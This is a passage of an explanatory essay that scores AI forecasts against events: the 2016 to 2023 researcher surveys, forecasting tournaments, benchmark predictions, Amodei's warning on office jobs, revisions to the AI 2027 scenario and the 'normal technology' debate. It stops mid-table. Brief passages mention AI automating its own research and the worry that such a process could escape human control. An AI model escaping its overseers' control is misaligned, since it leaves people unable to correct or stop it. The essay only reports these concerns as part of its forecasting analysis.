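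Cotra gave a 10% probability to transformative AI arriving by 2031, so AGI in 2030 would be a surprise under her model but wouldn't refute it. However, her rate of algorithmic progress, 1.3-fold a year, was too low by every later estimate, and it would still be an error even if transformative AI arrived in exactly 2050.

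## Expert surveys and forecasting contests scored against events, 2016 to 2026

Cotra's date for transformative AI was probably too late, while Hinton and Musk expected results too early. Surveys and contests are more useful than individual cases for judging which error is more common, because they include accurate forecasts as well as inaccurate ones.

### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

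In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) replied, and that respondents differed little in background from a sample of nonrespondents.

The survey covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and each task went to a random group of at least 24 people. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents gave three estimates for each task, for instance the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves.

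Respondents also forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their averaged forecast was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

Most of these researchers did not hold a strong version of the scaling view. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some of them how much less progress the previous decade would have brought with half as much of a given input. For hardware, this meant a fivefold fall in the cost of computing instead of a twentyfold one. The median answers were 50% less progress for hardware and for algorithms, 40% for training data and for funding, and 30% for the number of researchers. So the typical respondent thought better algorithms had mattered as much as cheaper computing.

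### How the wording moved the dates

Half of the respondents named a year for each probability, and the other half named a probability for each year. The two versions should have produced the same curve, but the group asked when machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, while the group asked for its chance of arriving within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

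A different change of wording had a much larger effect. Some respondents were asked first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then about the automation of all jobs. They gave a 50% chance of that happening within 90 years. Asked about the chance within 20 years, respondents gave a median of 10% for machines that beat people at every task and 0.01% for machines that could do every job. But a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every job. The medians also implied that AI researchers' own work would not be automated until ten years after machines became better than people at everything.

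Some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as one of several explanations for the gap, which appeared again in 2023.

Survey forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recalculated the 2016 results from the same answers, taking the median of the fitted curves' parameters instead of averaging the curves. This moved the date for a machine-written bestseller from 2049 to 2059 and the date for mastering a set of old Atari video games from 2025 to 2033. An error of a few years in these surveys may therefore come from the questionnaire or the arithmetic as much as from the researchers' beliefs.

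### The 2016 tasks ten years later

| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
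| Write good code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, but scorers disagree |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Probably 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | Arguably 2026 |

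Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 tasks in February 2023. He estimated that the forecasts implied about nine successes by then, and he counted ten. To measure accuracy he used the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29), so on average they had the pace about right.

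The researchers were less good at telling the tasks apart. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the real forecasts. Their ranking of the tasks did contain some information, because shuffling the forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. Levermore rounded most probabilities down, which probably made the forecasts look a little worse than they were. He found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming and more slowly in games and robotics, so they made the same mistake about order as Frey, Osborne and Lee.

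Such scores depend heavily on the judge. Zhang and colleagues counted only public achievements and found two by January 2022, when the 2016 forecasts had implied about four. Chance could explain the difference. One of the two was DeepMind's Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, but Levermore marked that task as not done three years later. Tasks that nobody finds worth attempting are also hard to judge. Respondents gave a 90% chance that by 2022 AI would beat the best people at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, and Levermore found no program that had. A large laboratory could perhaps have built one within a year, and the question required only that this be possible.

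The larger errors have appeared since then, in mathematics. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The researchers had expected this to happen about 24 years later than it did. Their forecast for when a machine would prove theorems fit for a top journal was probably more than 30 years too late. A strict judge might still call that task unmet, because it required a machine that works alone and chooses its own theorems, and a mathematician guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But that proof is far more important than a result needs to be for a top journal to publish it.

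### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Other surveys repeated the main questions:

| Survey | Respondents | Machine intelligence, 50% chance | Automation of all jobs, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 question had a lower bar, since machines only had to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Even so, the forecast date barely moved over six years in which OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3. It then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers as a group seem to have reacted to progress the public could also see, although many of them worked on the technology.

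Their forecasts for single tasks moved sooner. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 tasks they repeated, including 25 years earlier for writing a bestselling novel and 29 years earlier for the Putnam contest. The dates moved earlier even though the new survey had a stricter condition, that someone must have achieved the task and made it public. Yet 49 people who answered in both years moved their date for machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. The group is too small for that change to be statistically significant, but it gives no sign that these people had noticed an acceleration. In the 2019 survey, people's dates for single tasks also did not correlate significantly with their dates for machine intelligence, so a good record on the tasks may be weak evidence of accuracy on the bigger question.

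By 2023, respondents rated cheaper computing as the input that had mattered most over the previous decade, and algorithms and researcher effort as the least important. But Grace and colleagues thought the answers were too evenly spread to support the common view that cheaper computing is the dominant input. They also suspected that some people had misread the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have had no effect on progress or prevented all of it.

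The 2023 respondents gave more weight to computing, but their forecasts for mathematics were still inaccurate. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved three years after the survey. If an AI proof guided by a mathematician counts, the median forecast for solving such a problem was 24 years too late.

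### Steinhardt's questions about MATH and MMLU

Long-range forecasts are hard to score, so in 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned short-range ones through a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics.

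The best score on MATH at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% just before the first deadline, making nearly four years of expected progress in less than one. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% for June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist adversarial examples, forecasting about 70% when the result was about 67%. Sutskever had been too optimistic about the same problem in 2017.

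Extrapolating from model size would not have corrected the MATH forecast. The researchers who created the test measured how scores rose with model size and concluded that, if the trend continued, reaching strong results by making models bigger would be impractical. The trend did not account for better data or better use of a trained model. Minerva was very large, but Google had also trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

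### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger contest in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

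| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results count as perhaps one or two large surprises, because better general-purpose language models helped with all of them.

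The specialists' more accurate forecasts on AI are weaker evidence of insight than they seem, because the specialists may simply have been optimistic about their own field, which then sped up. Specialists in climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and this made them less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

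Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

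That result depends on the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a simple rule can easily predict both. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term dangers, so we can't use the scores to decide which participants to trust about the year 2100.

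### Revenue, public concern and an expert panel

Almost all of these questions are about what AI can do. A survey by the publisher AI Digest also covered revenue and public opinion. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
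| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

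The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. These forecasters had an easier task than Steinhardt's because they looked only a year ahead and had seen several years of fast progress.

The respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and Cotra, who took part in the survey, missed by almost as much. The low starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Public concern rose much less than they expected, so people who follow AI closely seem to have overestimated how much voters would worry about it, as well as underestimating how much customers would pay for it.

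Forecasters also underestimated one measure of danger, OpenAI's own rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They gave a 30% chance that the company would raise the rating from medium to high, and it did. The rating is a judgement of what the models could do, not a record of harm, so it is closer to a measure of capability than of impact.

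Two measures of adoption and public reaction in a single year are too few to show whether forecasts of AI's effects tend to err in one direction. None of the scored questions covers jobs lost, productivity or election results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that AGI forecasting in general also has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under the researchers' direction. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project invited people to repeat the exercise, so a second year of results should be available soon.

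The most ambitious attempt to fill the gap is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy institutes. It answers new questions in regular waves, including some about the effects of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a wave on the valuations and hiring of technology companies, among other subjects.

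Nobody seems to have published an accuracy score for the panel yet, but progress has already outpaced at least one of its capability forecasts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered questions about AI in science in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 14 months later. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the experts' forecast implied about a 7% chance of a result that early. This doesn't refute the forecast, but it is another case in which mathematics advanced faster than specialists expected. Programming also advanced faster than expected, on a smaller scale. The panel's median forecast for the hardest section of the benchmark LiveCodeBench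 Pro was a score of 14% in 2026, and a model scored 33% on one set of its questions after that wave had closed.

The panel's broadest question about the effects of AI will be harder to score. It describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, and the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) correctly objects that an expected share of the panel is not the probability of the outcome. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. Scoring the answers will therefore measure how well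 the panelists predicted one another's opinions, and only indirectly how well they predicted AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since repeated its question about AI's impact on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the new answers beside forecasts of AGI. Repeating the question will show how fast opinions change, long before anyone can check them against events.

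### Whether believing in scaling improved anyone's score

The AI Digest survey comes closest to testing this. Epoch AI compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

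This is a poor test of the scaling view. Someone can expect machine intelligence early without believing that compute drives progress, and can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly while doubting that they mean much. The survey also included few sceptics, and 90% of respondents expected machine intelligence by 2040. Comparing specialists with superforecasters in the 2022 tournament doesn't help either, since neither group was chosen for its view of what drives progress.

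The 2016 survey included a question about hardware and a set of dated forecasts, but too few people answered both to compare their answers. Only 64 people answered the hardware question. If each also forecast four tasks, that makes at most 256 forecasts across 32 tasks, or eight per task, four for each of the two wordings. The 2023 survey had nearly eight times as many respondents and around 250 estimates per task, so its individual answers might support a comparison as more of the tasks are done. Even then, the hardware question was about the past decade, and someone could credit cheap computing with earlier progress but expect it to matter less in future.

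None of the surveys or contests described here was designed to test whether people who are right about what drives AI progress are also better at forecasting its effects. Such a test would first record each person's view of how much compute and data matter, then ask the same people to forecast capability, adoption and impact by the same deadlines. If believing that compute and data drive progress helps only with forecasting capability, people who believe it should predict benchmark scores more accurately than sceptics, but not jobs or revenue.

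### The older record of optimism

Luke Muehlhauser examined the claim that researchers have promised AI too soon for seventy years, a common response to early forecasts of it. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra later wrote her report. Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job.

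Some early predictions about AI were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. Other famous examples are weaker evidence of optimism. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

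Muehlhauser called his findings impressions from a short study, and he couldn't say whether the critics of the time would have persuaded him. But he also describes a 1972 survey, which is better evidence than a collection of quotations. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. No such system existed by 2022, so the last group, which was the largest, was right, and nearly three in five were too optimistic.

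The individual forecasts that people usually cite are also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the expert surveys they reviewed put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but those since 2016 mostly put it between 2040 and 2070. Stricter definitions explain some of the change, but experts were also growing more cautious just as language models began to improve quickly. Adding years to every AI forecast to correct for the old failures would have made the 2016 date for folding laundry more accurate and the dates for mathematics even less accurate.

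## Checking present forecasts for the same errors

Forecasters predicted dates that were too early for radiology and driving and too late for mathematics, so moving every new date a few years in one direction would not help. Checking the reasoning behind a forecast before its deadline is more useful. Six checks cover most of the old errors and also apply to open forecasts, such as Dario Amodei's 2025 warning about office jobs and the scenario *AI 2027*.

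### Six checks and the errors they would have caught

1. Forecast inputs, capability, adoption and impact separately. Hinton went straight from what deep learning would do with images to how many radiologists hospitals should train. Putting a separate probability on hospitals using the software without a doctor would have made him ask who is allowed to sign a report.

2. Give every input a wide range and see how far the answer moves. Cotra used a single slow rate of algorithmic progress, and the rate that researchers measured later would have brought her date forward by 16 years.

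3. Say which tasks AI will do first, and why. Frey, Osborne and Lee expected machines to wash dishes before they wrote essays, largely because washing dishes seems simpler to people. It would have been better to ask where a computer could find many examples to learn from, how cheaply someone could check the result, and what a mistake would cost.

4. List the steps that AI does not speed up, such as official approval, liability, human review and customer demand. Many readers of OpenAI's 2019 announcement worried about how much propaganda a machine could write, when what propagandists lacked was an audience.

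5. Write down what would count as right or wrong, and by what date. Legg never defined the AGI he forecast in 2009, and Lee could call his jobs forecast accurate in 2024 without counting any jobs. It also helps to name events that should change the forecast before its deadline. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for anyone who expects AGI to take a long time: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

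6. Allow for early arrival as well as late. In 2023, machine-learning researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, and it needed three. Branwen made the same kind of mistake about how soon companies would release chatbots.

Checks like these are easy to devise once the errors are known, and nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters who use them do better.

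### A worked example

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will cut the number of bookkeepers in a country by a quarter by the end of 2030. They give a 0.8 probability that AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's routine work by then. If it can, they give a 0.5 probability that most firms will use it for that work. If both happen, they give a 0.4 probability that the number of bookkeepers will fall by a quarter. These numbers are invented.

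0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

The forecaster can then vary one number at a time:

| Step | Estimate | Plausible range | Chance of the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 14% to 18% |
| Most firms use it | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 10% to 22% |
| Employment falls by a quarter | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 8% to 24% |

Even certainty about the capability would raise the overall probability only from 16% to 20%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study how firms buy software and whether customers would want more bookkeeping if it became cheaper, which are the questions people who study scaling tend to know least about.

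A serious objection to this method is that splitting a claim into many steps can push the estimated probability too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he cleared all six. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Cotra's critics, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

One problem is that people estimate later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If AI can do a bookkeeper's work by 2030, it has probably also become cheap and familiar, so the 0.5 should describe firms in that world, not firms today. People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, while ten at 99% multiply to 90%. The multiplication also covers only one route to the result. For example, banks might build bookkeeping into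 their business accounts, so that few firms ever make a decision about adopting AI. If other routes had a 5% chance of producing the same fall in the remaining 84% of cases, the total would rise from 16% to 20%.

A forecaster can guard against this by estimating the whole claim before splitting it into steps, perhaps from how often similar occupations have lost a quarter of their jobs in four years. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one needs more work. Using few steps also helps, as does considering the opposite claim. Someone who arrives at 16% should be comfortable giving an 84% chance that no such fall will happen.

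### Where programmers' gains shrink

Programming offers some of the best evidence on what happens after AI becomes capable, because developers adopted AI early and keep records of nearly everything they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Developers seem to have got more work done, although they can meet a target partly by splitting their work into smaller changes.

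Much less of the gain seems to reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

The formula for radiologists' work gives a rough idea of why. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before:

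1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.30

That reproduces the 30% rise in releases. With the same share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it, test it and release it. The calculation is crude, since 180% is the top of the measured range and a release may now contain more than before. It also leaves out demand. People do not gain time to try new software when more of it is released, which may be why downloads lagged.

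The data in both studies almost certainly predate GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, which may be able to do more of the reviewing and testing. If so, releases should start to catch up with coding activity.

### Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the sequence that Amodei and others feared. AI companies would keep improving their models while the government said little and most workers paid no attention. Then, "almost overnight", employers would notice the savings. They would stop creating jobs, stop replacing people who left, and finally replace staff with AI agents.

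Amodei expected the first job losses in office work, a better choice than Lee's in 2018, when most of Lee's examples were manual jobs. Payroll records published since then show young workers losing ground in the office jobs most exposed to AI.

The forecast is much less suited to scoring. Amodei said "could" without giving a probability, and that word fits both a 5% chance and a 60% chance. His figures for job losses and unemployment may also be inconsistent. Nobody keeps an official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, but suppose they make up one in eight American jobs. Losing half of them would raise unemployment from about 4% to about 10% if none of the workers found other work or stopped looking. Reaching 20% would require heavy losses among experienced or manual workers as well.

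Amodei's sequence also includes almost nothing that would slow employers down once they see the savings. In the two studies of programmers, review and demand slowed things down even though the industry adopted AI eagerly.

Amodei has since changed his account more than once, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans." In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. That would preserve employment only if customers wanted ten times as much of the product. In June he returned to the more pessimistic view, saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology." Without a written probability, it is hard to tell which of these statements is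 his forecast.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a much more cautious assessment in July 2026. He saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole, where unemployment had been 4.2% in June. Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had softened, however. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database included at least one task that Claude could not do. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, but he conceded that this could change if AI automates innovation.

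Amodei and McCrory could both be right, but only if nearly all of the rise in unemployment comes between July 2027 and May 2030. American unemployment has climbed that fast before, from 5% to 10% in 22 months during the financial crisis. So the lower end of Amodei's range is possible, but it would take a shock about as severe as that one. Amodei also meant the interview partly as a warning, telling Axios that "the first step is warn." If governments act on it and the jobs survive, it will be hard to tell whether his forecast was wrong or government action prevented the losses.

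### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

Nearly two months before that interview, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a far more detailed forecast. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming and then research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because the distribution had a long tail of late dates, as Legg's did in 2009. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario to correct readers who had missed this.

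They also wrote down enough numbers to grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first nine months with events:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
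| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors judged that their quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally instead gives 75%, because seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. They also gave themselves a low score on how much AI was speeding up AI research. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this score came mostly from a new estimate of the level of speed-up, not its rate of growth.

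These authors had an interest in the result because they graded their own forecast, but they published every item and gave themselves a mediocre mark. They scored compute, benchmarks, company finances and research speed, so readers can learn little from the scores about effects on anyone outside the industry.

At 65% of the original pace, the change from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Then their dates began to come forward again:

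| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI could replace a company's programmers in late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same, in mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI could replace a company's researchers, probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland attributed the April change partly to METR's measurements in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave AI a 50% chance of being able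 to replace human researchers before 2029.

The November change came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks on it, studying internal data and interviewing staff. Scores on a combined index of tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they rose by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. With METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace due to AI alone was:

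1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old rate

Lifland and colleagues consider this speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They had underestimated the chance of it arriving early, although critics had mostly accused them of expecting AI too soon.

The 1.7 is uncertain because METR's 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. With the same 80% share, the pace due to AI would be between about 1.1 and 2.5 times the old rate. METR also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. Lifland and colleagues support their new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or the first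 half of 2028. Some of these start from figures about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Outside forecasters had expected from the start that progress would be slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. FutureSearch, whose team studied the models behind the scenario before building its own versions, pointed to bottlenecks in research, the commercial priorities of AI companies and government intervention. Those obstacles are the most likely to matter here, because research inside a single company needs few of the approvals that hold back radiology software or driverless taxis. The November forecast applies only if developers do not deliberately slow down.

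The best current evidence against the scenario's pace comes from ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times too high for both companies, and extrapolations from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times too high. Real research tasks are messier than test problems and harder to score, so the two measurements need not agree, but AI would have to do those messier tasks to replace human researchers.

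Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can replace researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is equally bad whether it fails because AI arrives that early or because AI takes longer. Given how far the authors' dates moved in 2026 alone, planning for both cases is safer than relying on any one of their medians.

### Whether adoption will take decades

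Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, most people's working lives may not change soon afterwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who studied AI in the 2024 elections, made the main case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat new AI methods, useful products and widespread adoption as separate processes that move at different speeds, and expect large economic effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

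Electricity is the usual precedent. American factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the work done in them to suit the motors.

Programming is a good test of this view, since few rules prevent a company from replacing a programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They argue that AI shortens only the building, and that greater capability alone will not remove the need for people in the other two parts. The gap between coding activity and releases fits this argument well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that individual careers may still be unstable, which also fits the evidence on young workers.

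Narayanan went further in September 2026, predicting that even full automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break. He expected AI to take any task that someone could specify, and people to do the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. This prediction is hard to test as stated, because whenever AI takes over some of that work, one can say that somebody must have learned to specify it. A forecast of how many people will hold such jobs in a given year would be much easier to judge.

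The main reply is that AI able to do a whole job would not need the long reorganisation that electricity did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such a system a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. Employers already know how to use someone who reads email, joins calls and edits documents, so they could hire the AI without redesigning anything. Much of the cost of adopting new technology comes from office work, such as connecting old databases, writing procedures and preparing applications for approval. If AI can do that work too, adoption should speed up as capability grows, which never happened with electric motors.

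This is a good reason not to treat 40 years as a law, but it applies much less to steps that depend on someone's authority or wishes. An AI system could prepare a perfect application for permission to read scans without a doctor, but officials would still have to change Medicare's payment rule. Faster work also can't create customers who want ten times as much of a product. The reply also depends on AI that can do a whole job, and McCrory's data from July suggest that Claude could not yet do one.

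Speed will probably differ greatly between sectors. An AI company can change how it does research without asking anyone, and METR's findings suggest its research is already moving faster. That is some evidence against Narayanan's September argument that handing tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. He could answer that test scores are a poor measure of progress, which he thinks people can judge only in retrospect. He agrees that a research process running entirely without people would be different, and he wants regulators to concentrate on preventing such a process from escaping human control.

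### What each side expects by the end of 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that there is no easy middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The two sides do expect different things over the next two years. Narayanan and Kapoor have not published probabilities, so their column gives what their argument implies:

| Question | Lifland and colleagues, and Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
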